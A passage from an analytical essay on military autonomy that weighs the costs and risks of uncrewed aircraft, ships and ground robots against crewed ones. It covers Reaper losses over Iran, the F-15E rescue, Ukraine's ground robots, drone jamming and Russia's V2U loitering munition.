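The uncrewed RQ-4 costs 38% less per flying hour to run than the crewed P-8, but only 17% less when the purchase price is included. The RQ-4 is cheaper to buy, but its price is spread over fewer flying hours because the Congressional Budget Office expected it to have a shorter life, partly due to accidents. Between 1994 and 2019, the RQ-4 fleet lost 23 aircraft per million flying hours, while the Navy lost no P-8s.

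*A Note on Estimating the Relative Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Keating, Kerman and Arthur, 2022) concludes that, in general, the usual cost per flying hour makes uncrewed aircraft look cheaper than they are because it leaves out their short service lives and frequent losses. The article uses the same 38% and 17% figures as CBO, so it explains CBO's method but doesn't independently confirm the result.

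The RQ-4's 17% cost advantage depends on how long the aircraft lasts. It disappears if the average life falls to about 10,100 hours, because spreading $239 million over that many hours adds $23,600 to the cost of each, which raises the total to the P-8's. At 100 losses per million hours, roughly four times the historical rate, the average life could not exceed 10,000 hours however well the aircraft was built. An enemy with good air defences could easily cause losses on that scale, though it would presumably also shoot down some crewed P-8s.

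The two aircraft also do different work. The P-8 can carry more equipment, and CBO notes that having people on board may make some missions more likely to succeed. Acquisition Talk points out that the P-8's running costs were recorded early in its life and may rise as it ages, which would favour the RQ-4. But CBO used a projection of 589 flying hours a year for the P-8, and the fleet had recently flown more than that. If the airframes last, the extra flying would spread the P-8's price over more hours. Acquisition Talk suggests comparing the crewed E-11A with the EQ-4B, a version of the Global Hawk. That would be a fairer test of what the crew costs, because both aircraft relay communications over a battlefield.

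### Losses over Iran

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged in the war with Iran between 28 February and early October. Forty-nine were uncrewed, including at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers, propeller-driven attack drones flown by remote pilots. Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes* reports that 135 Reapers remained, so the Air Force had lost about a quarter of its Reaper fleet.

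The maker puts the price of a Reaper at about $16 million, while the Air Force has said that one with full mission equipment can cost up to $50 million. Replacing the 45 lost Reapers would cost between $720 million and $2.25 billion. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said in September that Reapers had hit more than 800 targets. If the two counts cover roughly the same period, the force lost about one aircraft for every 18 targets, or $0.9 million to $2.8 million in aircraft per target. These figures exclude the many targets that Reapers found for other aircraft to strike.

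The list does not show whether a crewed aircraft would have survived better, because it does not give the number of missions each type flew. Wilsbach told Congress in May that no other aircraft came close to the Reaper's number of strikes, and some of its targets were in heavily defended areas. Commanders may have accepted more risk because nobody was on board. Being able to take such risks is valuable, but remote control allows it as much as autonomy does.

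Uncrewed aircraft also become less disposable as their price rises. When Wilsbach was asked about replacing the lost Reapers with the newer MQ-9B, he worried about the cost and called it "a significant loss if you get one shot down". The Air Force now wants hundreds of simpler aircraft at no more than about $10 million each, excluding mission equipment.

### The price of a Collaborative Combat Aircraft

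The Air Force's main attempt to build cheaper combat jets is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the service awarded the contracts in June 2026. General Atomics builds the FQ-42A, whose test version fired the live missiles reported in December, and Anduril builds the FQ-44A. *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (Primary Ignition, 2026), an article for investors, says the contracts cover the first 150 aircraft and that the first production FQ-44A left the assembly line in July.

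The usual price quoted is $20 million. UA.News' *Kratos values Valkyrie drones at $6–8 million*, citing The War Zone, describes this as the target average at full-rate production and says the final price has not been disclosed. According to Defense Daily, the figure covers the air vehicle, and the mission package costs extra. An Air Force official has said the programme is beating its cost goal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*.

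The first aircraft will probably cost more than the target. The Air Force requested $996.5 million for 2027 to buy CCAs. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants to procure first CCA drones in 2027* (2026), the budget analyst Travis Sharp expected this to buy around 30 aircraft at about $33 million each, because early aircraft cost more than later ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine calculated that the money would buy about 40 if the price fell below $25 million. It also noted that the budget includes initial spare parts, so dividing it by the number of aircraft overstates the price of each.

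Development costs make a bigger difference. Primary Ignition cites a trade publisher's estimate, not an official one, of $4.5 billion to buy the first batch and $8.9 billion with development included. Spread over 150 aircraft, that is $30 million each without development and about $59 million with it. If the same $4.4 billion of development served 500 aircraft, it would add less than $9 million to each. A larger fleet lowers the cost of software per aircraft because each extra copy costs almost nothing, whereas the thousandth pilot needs about as much training as the first. But the air force gets this saving only if it buys the large fleet and does not have to redevelop the software for each new model.

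A cheaper design already exists. Kratos, another American company, says its Valkyrie jet drone costs $6 million to $8 million, though this excludes certain mission systems (Trevithick, 2026, *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*). In 2024 its chief executive mentioned prices as low as $4 million each for a batch of 100. Kratos aims to build 40 a year by 2028.

The Air Force won't necessarily employ fewer pilots. The Congressional Research Service reports that the service wants CCAs to expand the fighter fleet and protect pilots at a lower cost than current fighters. The saving comes from not having to buy more crewed fighters. Operators also remain involved. When an FQ-44A prototype fired a missile at a simulated target in July, software received the target data and a person authorised the shot.

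### Ships without cabins

Taking people off a ship could save more than taking them off an aircraft, because a ship's crew lives on board. A ship designed for no crew can do without cabins, kitchens, toilets, fresh-water equipment, lifeboats and most of the corridors and stairs. Engineers can also put machinery in spaces too cramped or hot for a person. The hull can then be smaller, so it needs a less powerful engine, which burns less fuel and needs smaller tanks. A navy that only removes the crew from an existing ship saves their wages but still has a hull built to house them.

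DARPA's No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme aimed for the full saving from removing the crew. Its designers assumed from the start that nobody would ever be on board at sea, and the resulting ship, Defiant, has no crew accommodation.

Maintenance is the hard part. If a ship develops a small fault, such as a blocked filter, every 200 hours on average, it will have an average of 3.6 faults on a 30-day (720-hour) voyage. If the faults occur at random, the chance of having none is e^(−3.6), or less than 3%. A crew might fix each fault in an hour, but an uncrewed ship has to keep going with all of them.

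Duplicate equipment makes a ship without a mechanic less likely to be stranded. If an engine has a 20% chance of failing during the voyage, a ship with three independent engines, any one of which can bring it home, has a 0.2³ or 0.8% chance of losing them all. But the navy has to buy three engines, and contaminated fuel might stop all of them at once. Repairs that a mechanic would have made at sea also have to be done in port. If repairs keep each ship in port half the time instead of a third, a navy that wants ten at sea needs 20 ships rather than 15.

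Savings from smaller crews can be misleading, as the US Navy has already learned. In the 2000s it reduced the crews of many warships, expecting better technology and help from shore to make up for the missing sailors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found overworked sailors and deferred maintenance. In a hypothetical case, removing 30 sailors who each cost $100,000 a year would save $9 million over three years. If neglected pumps and rust then added $10 million to the next overhaul, the Navy would lose $1 million overall, but the saving would appear before the repair bill and in a different budget.

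These audits count more strongly against small crews than against having no crew. The Navy had cut people from ships that still needed them, whereas the designers of Defiant could choose every component knowing that nobody would be aboard to repair it. A ship with a very small crew may be worse than one with a full crew or none, because it needs living space and safety equipment but has too few people to do the repairs. Whether an uncrewed ship is cheaper depends on how long it can stay at sea between repairs, and a short demonstration in good weather would provide little evidence of that. Navies are spending on such vessels anyway. CSIS's *Reaching Farther, Risking Less* traced a marked increase in the US Navy's spending on remotely crewed systems, part of which went to maritime ones.

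### Uncrewed does not mean unstaffed

Moving operators ashore may save little on payroll. CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* warns that remotely crewed systems do not directly lower costs if a force staffs and operates them as it does crewed ones. Long flights add to staffing costs because an aircraft that stays up for a whole day needs several shifts of operators.

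CSIS counts three to six people for a strike by one small attack drone in Ukraine. A pilot steers the drone, someone else watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack. Software that flies the drone replaces the pilot and perhaps the person watching the feeds, but someone still has to attach the explosive.

Automating only part of a crew's work can still save a lot of labour. For example, a team of four might need ten minutes to prepare a drone and another 20 to fly it to its target. Handling one drone at a time, the team would make two strikes an hour, so each would take two person-hours. If the drone flew itself after launch, the engineer and the commander could send off six an hour without the other two members, and each strike would take a third of a person-hour, one-sixth of the labour with half the team.

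But the commander has to approve the attack before launch. If he wants to see the target through the drone's camera first, he needs a working link and has to monitor that drone until it reaches the target. This limits him to about three strikes an hour, unless he watches several drones at once. Much of the labour saving therefore comes from giving up a late check on the target, which is also the last chance to recall the drone.

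### Cheap machines and absent operators

The formula can separate the effect of an aircraft's price from the effect of who flies it. People who argue that autonomy saves money often combine the two by comparing an expensive crewed jet with a cheap drone.

This example compares a crewed fighter, at an assumed price of $90 million plus $10.2 million to train its pilot, with a drone at the CCA's target price of $20 million. Each has a 1% chance of being lost per mission, and for simplicity the pilot never survives when the aircraft is lost. The war is long enough that almost every aircraft is lost before it wears out, so each lasts about 100 missions on average.

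| | Aircraft, per mission | Lost pilot training, per mission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed fighter | $900,000 | $102,000 | $1,002,000 |
| The same fighter under remote control | $900,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Cheap drone under remote control | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Cheap drone with a machine controller | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

Of the $802,000 the drone saves, $700,000 comes from the cheaper aircraft and $102,000 from not losing a pilot. Replacing the remote pilot with software saves wages, which are not part of that total. Two operators working four hours at $150 an hour each would cost $1,200, well under 1% of the cost of the drone they are risking.

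The division is a little unfair to uncrewed aircraft, because part of their low price comes from having nobody inside. Whether the aircraft is autonomous or remotely piloted, designers can leave out the cockpit and accept a less reliable engine, because a failure will not kill a pilot. The fighter is still cheaper if it takes more than five drones to do its job, or if one drone can do the job but gets shot down more than five times as often.

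The comparison is different for very small drones. At the same wage, the two person-hours in the Ukrainian example cost $300, while the drone itself might cost $500. A machine controller cuts the labour to $50, saving $250 per strike. But an attack drone destroys its computer along with itself, so if the extra processor and sensors cost more than $250, each strike costs more than it would with a crew. The force may still have good reasons other than cost to want the extra hardware, such as a shortage of pilots or jamming that keeps cutting the links.

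The low price of drones matters most because of what it forces the other side to spend. CSIS reports that in October 2025 Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, which carry explosives over long distances, and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. If a drone costs $50,000 and the missile that intercepts it costs $1 million (both assumed), 1,000 drones cost the attacker $50 million and stopping them costs the defender $1 billion. Any single interception may still be worth the money. For example, a drone with a 10% chance of destroying a $100 million aircraft threatens $10 million in damage on average, ten times the price of the interceptor. But the defender may run out of interceptors or money before the attacker runs out of drones.

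Defending against smaller drones is expensive even if no one fires a shot. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that a layered defence for one military site would cost $74 million to buy and install and $5 million a year to support, and would last four to five years. The total comes to $20 million to $24 million a year, enough to buy at least 10,000 small attack drones at an assumed $2,000 each. The attacker can send them all to one site, but the defender has to protect every site that matters, and CBO puts the purchase cost for 100 sites at about $7.4 billion. The defender pays this whether software or a remote pilot flies the drones.

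## Are crews too easily harmed, captured or exhausted?

The premise that operators are fragile combines four claims. Human bodies limit what a vehicle can do, enemies can kill or capture the people inside it, losing them does political damage, and they are hard to replace when recruits are few. Remote control already removes some of these problems, because a remote pilot does not black out in a sharp turn or get captured when the aircraft crashes. So evidence for taking the crew out of a vehicle is not always evidence for giving control to a machine.

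### Acceleration, oxygen and sleep

In a hard turn at 9 g, nine times the normal pull of gravity, an 80 kg pilot feels as if he weighs 720 kg, and his heart struggles to pump blood up to his brain. A trained pilot who tenses his muscles and wears a suit that squeezes his legs can bear about 9 g for some seconds. Engineers design fighters such as the F-16 for roughly the same load, since a stronger airframe would be heavier and the pilot could not withstand the harder turns it allowed.

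An uncrewed jet could turn harder if engineers built it to. In a level turn at speed v and a load of n times gravity, an aircraft flies a circle of radius

r = v²/(g√(n² − 1)), where g is 9.81 metres per second squared.

At 250 metres a second, a 9 g turn has a radius of about 710 metres, and reversing direction takes 9 seconds. At 12 g the radius shrinks to 530 metres and the reversal takes 6.7 seconds.

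However, the wings have to produce a third more lift, and the drag caused by lift grows with the square of the lift, so it rises by nearly 80%. The jet loses speed sooner, and its stronger frame leaves less weight for fuel and weapons. The tighter turn is most useful in close combat. It might also help the jet evade missiles, though many of them can pull 30 g or more. Replacing the pilot of an existing F-16 with software would allow almost no tighter a turn, because the airframe has about the same g limit as the pilot.

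High altitude also endangers crews. According to *AI, autonomy, and airpower* (2019), an article that predicts the eventual end of military pilots, people run seriously short of oxygen at about 20,000 feet and can fly effectively for only a few seconds at 50,000. At about 63,000 feet, blood starts to boil at normal body temperature. But engineers solved these problems decades ago with pressurised cabins and suits, and the crewed U-2 spy plane routinely flies higher than that.

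The need for sleep is harder to solve through engineering. The article gives the U-2's limit as 12 hours, after which its pilots reportedly feel "completely wiped", while an uncrewed Global Hawk once flew for 34.3 hours. If the area to be watched is four hours from base, a U-2 can spend four hours there and a Global Hawk more than 26, so continuous watch takes six U-2 flights a day but less than one Global Hawk flight. Some of the difference comes from the design of the aircraft, and the rest comes from operators on the ground changing shifts, which remote control allows.

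### The rescue in Iran

CSIS illustrates the vulnerability of crews with an American F-15E that was shot down over south-western Iran at 4:40 a.m. local time on 3 April 2026. According to the chronology in Military Times' *The rescue mission that brought 2 F-15E Strike Eagle crew members home* (2026), a shoulder-fired missile hit the jet, and the pilot and weapons officer ejected and landed miles apart. Iran offered about $60,000 for information leading to their capture.

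The official account, *Leaders Praise Troops Who Rescued Downed Airmen in Iran* (U.S. Department of War, 2026), describes two rescue missions. In the first, 21 aircraft went in and brought out the pilot. The second, for the weapons officer alone, used 155 aircraft, the number CSIS gives for the whole rescue. Many of them were there to draw Iranian searchers to the wrong places. Military Times lists 64 fighters, 48 tankers, four bombers and only 13 rescue aircraft among the 155.

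The weapons officer waited 50 hours for rescue. His parachute had partly failed, and he broke his back when he hit the ground at over 70 miles an hour (Slayton, 2026, *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue*). Almost 100 American troops landed in Iran during the operation. Israel postponed strikes to avoid interfering, and President Trump said some of his military advisers had preferred not to launch the second mission.

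The official account describes the first mission as taking heavy fire "without casualties". But according to Military Times, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that small-arms fire had wounded crew members on a rescue helicopter. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) reports in its list of losses that Iranian fire damaged that helicopter and brought down an A-10 attack jet. American forces also destroyed two transport planes and four small helicopters of their own during rescue operations. These eight aircraft, lost or damaged after the F-15E, make up a quarter of all the crewed aircraft on the list.

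Rescues on this scale were rare, though. By then American forces had flown more than 10,000 combat sorties over Iran, and this was the first crewed aircraft confirmed lost to Iranian fire. Even if we assume the rescue cost $500 million, that is less than $50,000 per sortie. The argument is stronger for a war against better air defences. At a loss rate of 1%, the same 10,000 sorties would have left 100 crews to find in five weeks. No air force could send 155 aircraft after each of them, and many would be left to hide or surrender.

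The losses might also have been rare because commanders gave some of the most dangerous work to Reapers. The 45 lost Reapers would have carried 90 people if their two-person crews had flown on board. This overstates the lives saved, since commanders would presumably have been more careful with people inside. Still, nobody had to rescue a Reaper pilot. General Wilsbach called the drone perhaps the most valuable player of the campaign and counted its pilot's safety among its advantages, according to ČT24's *Írán Američanům zničil skoro čtvrtinu klíčových dronů, píše WP*.

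Taking people out of cockpits does less to protect everyone else, because uncrewed aircraft also need staffed bases. Of the 32 crewed aircraft on the CRS list, 15 were parked at bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan when Iranian attacks damaged them. The list mentions only six deaths, all on a tanker that crashed in Iraq after an incident involving another tanker.

### From tank loaders to ground robots

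Armies began removing people from ground vehicles long before anyone called it autonomy. The American M1 Abrams tank has a crew of four: a commander, a gunner, a driver and a loader, who lifts each shell into the gun. In the 1960s the Soviet Union introduced the T-64, which had a mechanical loader and a crew of three. Later Soviet and Russian tanks also had crews of three, as does France's Leclerc. Because nobody has to stand in the turret to handle shells, the tank can be lower and lighter.

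A human loader also helps to repair tracks, carry ammunition and guard the tank at night. If the crew take turns to keep watch for eight hours, each member loses two hours of sleep in a crew of four, and two hours and 40 minutes in a crew of three. The Soviet design also put the remaining crew in more danger. It stored shells in a ring beneath them, and a hit that gets through the armour can set off the whole ring. Automatic loaders do not require this layout. The Leclerc keeps the shells for its automatic loader in a separate compartment at the back of the turret.

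In Ukraine, remotely controlled ground robots now make whole trips that soldiers used to make, bringing in supplies and carrying out the wounded, because small attack drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. The robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), or about 1,000 a day and more than four times the 7,511 completed in January. Most missions were simple supply runs, but robots also attack, scout, lay and clear mines, and launch drones. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), which relays figures from Ukraine's Defence Ministry, reports 19,969 missions in July. By late August the ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots, almost twice as many as in all of 2025.

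The ministry says each mission potentially saves soldiers' lives. But a robot spares a soldier only if someone would otherwise have gone, and some of these missions may have carried things no commander would have risked a life to deliver. Successful missions also earn units points to spend on equipment, so units have a reason to log every mission and perhaps to favour easy ones.

The count covers successful missions, so it does not show how many robots fail to arrive, but the contracts allow a rough check. Ukraine logged about 102,000 missions between January and 20 August. If it had lost 22,000 robots, the number on order, in that time, it would have completed fewer than five missions per robot lost. The real ratio is probably higher, because the fleet was growing and many of those robots had presumably not been delivered yet.

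Ukrainian figures for Russian ground robot losses conflict. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's tally, which goes back to 2022, stood at only 3,213 on 23 November, possibly because a hit does not always destroy a robot and the same robot can be hit several times. Neither number gives a loss rate without a count of Russian missions. Ukraine says these losses force Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. If so, robots protect soldiers only as long as the army has enough robots.

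### The "Army of Robots"

Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July 2026, announced a private initiative called the "Army of Robots" on 26 September to develop machines that could replace infantry. Two of its goals are for a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and for an assault without infantry to take an enemy position within 12 months (The Indian Express, *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative*). The target price is $10,000 to $20,000 per machine, and tens of thousands would be needed (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*). They would carry ammunition, pull out the wounded, clear mines and hold positions.

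These plans come from someone who is looking for investors and engineers, and the announcement came with an AI-generated video. Meeting his six-month goal would not prove much, because engineers could prepare one machine for one killing, whereas holding a trench means working for weeks in mud and cold under attack.

Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* (2026) reports that Fedorov expects humanoids to do simpler jobs, such as reloading a machine gun, changing a battery or installing a sensor. At present, a soldier generally has to reload a robot's gun or change its battery. The Indian Express reports that after the well-publicised assaults by ground robots alone, soldiers still had to go in to occupy and secure the ground.

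### When recruits are scarce

A country can lose pilots much faster than it can train them. In June 1967, Israel's surprise attack killed about 100 of Egypt's 350 qualified combat pilots within three hours, according to *AI, autonomy, and airpower*. The article quotes an American estimate that preparing a fighter pilot to lead combat missions takes about five years.

Pilots can be scarce in peacetime as well. In fiscal year 2017, the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps each had about a quarter fewer fighter pilots than funded posts. The following year, British auditors found that the country's forces were 800 pilots short, or 23% below requirement. Airlines were competing for the same people and, according to an American general, paid 17% more on average.

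Remote control did not solve the shortage of recruits. American demand for drone pilots rose from 1,366 in 2013 to 2,404 in 2018, because each aircraft still needed someone to fly it. Autonomy could reduce the number of people needed. Keeping 20 drones in the air around the clock takes 60 pilots a day if each flies one drone for eight hours, but only 12 if each can supervise five drones. A shortage of recruits is therefore a reason to prefer software to remote operators.

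Japan's personnel shortage extends beyond pilots. Its young population is shrinking, and its Self-Defense Forces have repeatedly missed their recruitment targets. The government's 2022 defence strategy treats uncrewed systems as a way to limit casualties and promotes automation to save personnel. But uncrewed vehicles still need staff, and the military must compete with civilian employers for the technicians and programmers who maintain them.

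Machines can be hard to replace too. ČT24 reports that the Reaper's manufacturer stopped making it the year before the war with Iran, after the Air Force said it planned to buy no more. An air force that loses many aircraft of a discontinued type may have trained operators with no aircraft to fly.

### Damage with nobody on board

A machine does not need sleep, but it may not survive a fault that a crew could have dealt with. During the search for the F-15E's pilot, Iranian fire badly damaged an A-10, but its pilot flew it to Kuwaiti airspace before he ejected. Kim Campbell, a retired Air Force colonel who landed a badly damaged A-10 in 2003, told Military Times that pilots decide whether to land or eject by assessing the damage, talking to the pilot flying alongside and testing how well the aircraft still responds.

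Software can do some of this, and it can also rescue a pilot. *AI, autonomy, and airpower* describes a system that takes over an aircraft to prevent a crash when the pilot is incapacitated, and which reportedly saved an F-16 in Syria. Engineers foresaw that situation, but a crew has a better chance than software of coping with a failed link or damage that nobody planned for. Some of the 45 Reapers crashed after losing contact with their operators, according to an American official cited in Business Today's *Pentagon faces $1.3 billion blow*. A pilot on board might have flown those aircraft home.

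Small faults can strand a ground vehicle that has no crew. A tank crew can often refit a track that has come off, but a robot with wire around its axle stays where it is. If it was carrying a wounded soldier, he is stuck in the open and somebody may have to go and get him.

Sending a robot first still reduces the risk to rescuers, even if they sometimes have to go after all. Suppose that four people carrying a stretcher each have a 2% chance of being killed, an average of 0.08 deaths per trip. If a robot goes first and the four have to follow only when it gets stuck, one time in ten, the average falls by 90%, to 0.008. The wounded soldier may still be worse off, because he waits longer for treatment when the robot fails, and nobody is beside him to stop the bleeding while the robot carries him.

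### Do fewer casualties make war easier to start?

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who must bear the hardships of a war will hesitate to begin one. If machines take over the fighting, a government can risk fewer of its own people, so it may start wars it would otherwise have avoided. *AI, autonomy, and airpower* cites research which found that American public support for a war falls as casualties rise. It also reports that the United States carried out about 568 drone strikes between 2002 and mid-2015 without a pilot casualty. These strikes fit Kant's argument but do not prove it, because without drones the United States might have attacked many of the same targets with cruise missiles or crewed jets.

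Uncrewed weapons may reduce a country's own deaths while increasing deaths on the other side. Suppose they cut the country's deaths per war by 80%, and it fights twice as many wars as a result. Its own deaths still fall by 60%. If each war is as destructive to the enemy and to civilians as before, their deaths double. Voters who follow only their own army's casualties would think things had improved.

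Uncrewed vehicles can also make it easier to stay out of a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said would have killed about 150 people. He pointed out that nobody had been on board the drone. A dead or captured crew would have made that decision much harder. But Iran might not have fired so readily at a crewed aircraft.

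The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that commanders have a duty not to order anyone to take a lethal risk that does nothing to help a justified mission succeed. For example, police who have a working bomb-disposal robot should not send an officer to the bomb instead. The duty to use a machine applies only if it can do the job about as well as a person, including telling soldiers from civilians. Keeping its users safe also does not justify an unjust war.

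Kant's worry is about governments deciding whether to fight, while Strawser's duty applies to commanders who already have a justified mission, so one can accept both. A parliament that fears easy wars could require a vote before uncrewed attacks, which seems fairer than keeping soldiers in danger to make politicians more cautious. Kant's worry also hardly applies to a country such as Ukraine, which is defending itself against an invasion.

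Strawser's own case was about remotely piloted aircraft, whose operators are already far from the fighting. The duty he describes gives a commander a reason to replace those operators with software only if they have to work within the enemy's reach, or if losing the link to the aircraft would put other soldiers at risk.

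## Why remote control does not settle the matter

Remote control can already keep operators out of danger, so a force needs another reason to replace them. The usual reason is that communication links fail in war. Ukraine is the best test of this, because both sides build several million drones a year and jam each other's links all along the front.

### How a link works and fails

The most common strike weapon there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Its link sends video and readings such as signal strength to the pilot, and sends back commands that constantly adjust the drone's tilt, heading and power. Losing either the video or the commands usually ends the attack, because the pilot can no longer see from the drone or can no longer steer it.

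A jammer near the target has an advantage because, in open air, received power falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres from it, the noise arrives (10,000 ÷ 200)², or 2,500, times as strong as the commands. Good antennas and coding make up part of the difference, but the pilot's disadvantage grows as the drone approaches the jammer. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and use much larger ones to disrupt whole areas. Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfere with Ukraine's own drones.

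Terrain can break a radio link even without enemy interference. If a pilot's antenna stands 4 metres high and a 50-metre hill lies halfway to a target 20 km away, the hill blocks the signal below about 100 metres at the target. A diving drone therefore loses contact in the last seconds of its attack. The pilot can keep the drone high for most of the route, but it has to come down near the ground to strike.

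Delay also makes aiming less accurate. CSIS reports that FPV pilots face delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 50 km/h covers 28 to 42 metres. Pilots who control large drones through satellites 36,000 km up face a delay of at least half a second, because both the video and the pilot's commands have to travel up to the satellite and back down.

What a drone does after it loses its link depends on its equipment. A basic FPV drone falls or drifts. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance kit, the VGI-9, that lets the pilot fix the drone's altitude, speed and direction when the signal fades, so that it flies on through the jamming. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that uses landmarks such as crossroads to work out its position, then either returns home or continues until it picks up satellite navigation again. Some software lets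 a drone finish an attack if the pilot has already marked the target.

### How many drones get through

CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Fedorov, the former defence minister, claimed that they carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He made the claim while promoting his "Army of Robots", and the two figures may not count the same thing. By either figure, a failure of drone links would affect most of the strikes in this war.

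Neither army publishes how many drones it loses to jamming. The closest substitute is the hit rate, but nets, bad weather, broken parts and pilot error also lower it. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates had fallen and that jamming was the main problem, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. CSIS collected its figures in interviews with Ukrainian officials, operators and manufacturers. Azhnyuk, whose company, the Fourth Law, makes guidance modules, gave The Kyiv Independent preliminary results from one brigade.

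| Who gave the figures | Without machine guidance | With machine guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | Around 80% (a prediction) |
| CSIS, from interviews | 10–20% in general, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% |
| The Fourth Law, from one brigade | 20% | 80% |

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial in which pilots attacked similar targets on the same day with and without the software. Pilots may save their better drones for clear weather and large vehicles, and manufacturers benefit from high numbers.

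Guidance that takes over near the target cannot rescue a drone that crashed on the way, so for 75% of drones with this guidance to hit, as in the CSIS figures, at least 75% must get close enough for the pilot to mark a target. If ordinary drones get that far equally often and only 15% hit, at most one in five of those that arrive hits. That is plausible where small jammers surround the target, but much less so where jamming covers the whole route.

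CSIS reports that guidance reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Even if it only doubled the hit rate, from 15% to 30%, a force could pay twice as much for each drone without spending more per hit.

Soldiers at the front are less enthusiastic. Bohdan, a drone pilot, told Euromaidan Press that the targeting software his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. Soldiers and technicians interviewed for The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) said that such weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. New pilots may therefore gain the most. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the self-guiding functions in half an hour to a day.

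### From steering a drone to choosing its target

Software can take over more or less of an attack:

1. The pilot chooses the target and steers the drone all the way to it.
2. The pilot chooses the target on the screen, and software flies the last stretch.
3. People choose a place, such as a fuel depot, and software chooses what to hit there.
4. People choose an area to search, and software finds and chooses the target.

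When software flies only the last stretch, the pilot still decides whether to attack. With Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, the pilot moves a square cursor over a vehicle and approves the attack. The software then keeps the drone pointed at that part of the picture. The New York Times reports that early versions could do this from 400 metres and the summer 2025 version from 2,000 metres. At an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, the time between the pilot's decision and the impact grew from 16 seconds to 80. Locking on from farther away lets the drone get through a wider ring of jammers, but it also leaves more time for a civilian to walk into the camera's view.

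The best-known example is a strike described in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (November 2025). A pilot with the call sign Mex hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away, and said he could not have done so without the guidance software. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that the drone finished the attack after jamming or some other problem disrupted its link. The Reuters article says that drones of this kind can continue after losing contact, but it does not say that this one did.

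A strike near the occupied village of Borysivka is better documented. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones there. A pilot called Lipa then attacked with a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa and his navigator compared the picture with a map, agreed on the building, and handed control to the software. The Bumblebee lost contact on the way down but still hit the outer wall. The New York Times could not establish whether the strike harmed anyone.

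Guiding a drone can be hard to separate from choosing its target. Mex said that his system was trained on objects such as cars and motorcycles, and that when he marks a point from two or three kilometres away, the system adjusts the aim to the car. If a bus is parked beside an army truck, that adjustment might determine which one the drone hits.

Jamming near the target is a good reason to let software fly the last stretch, but not to let it choose the target, because by then the pilot has usually seen the target and can mark it. The argument for letting software choose applies only when the link fails before anyone can see the target and the target may have moved since the last reconnaissance. A drone can reach a fixed target, such as a fuel tank, with stored pictures and good navigation.

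### What the wreckage shows

Russia's V2U is the main evidence that machines already choose targets in this war. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), its first known combat use was in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By mid-May, a Ukrainian expert who had inspected the wrecks estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 a day.

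The wrecks that Ukraine's military intelligence described in June 2025 contained a small computer built around a Jetson Orin, a processor module from the American company Nvidia (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). They also contained a modem with a Ukrainian mobile carrier's SIM card (Militarnyi, *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*). Operators could use the modem to take over and fly the drone by hand (UNITED24 Media, *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*), so the early hardware does not show whether a person or the computer chose the targets.

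*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted later, in October and November 2025, had no modem or any other means of outside communication, so nobody could have steered or recalled them in flight. The missing modem does not show what the software did. It might have searched for vehicles and picked one, or it might have flown the drone to a place that somebody chose before launch.

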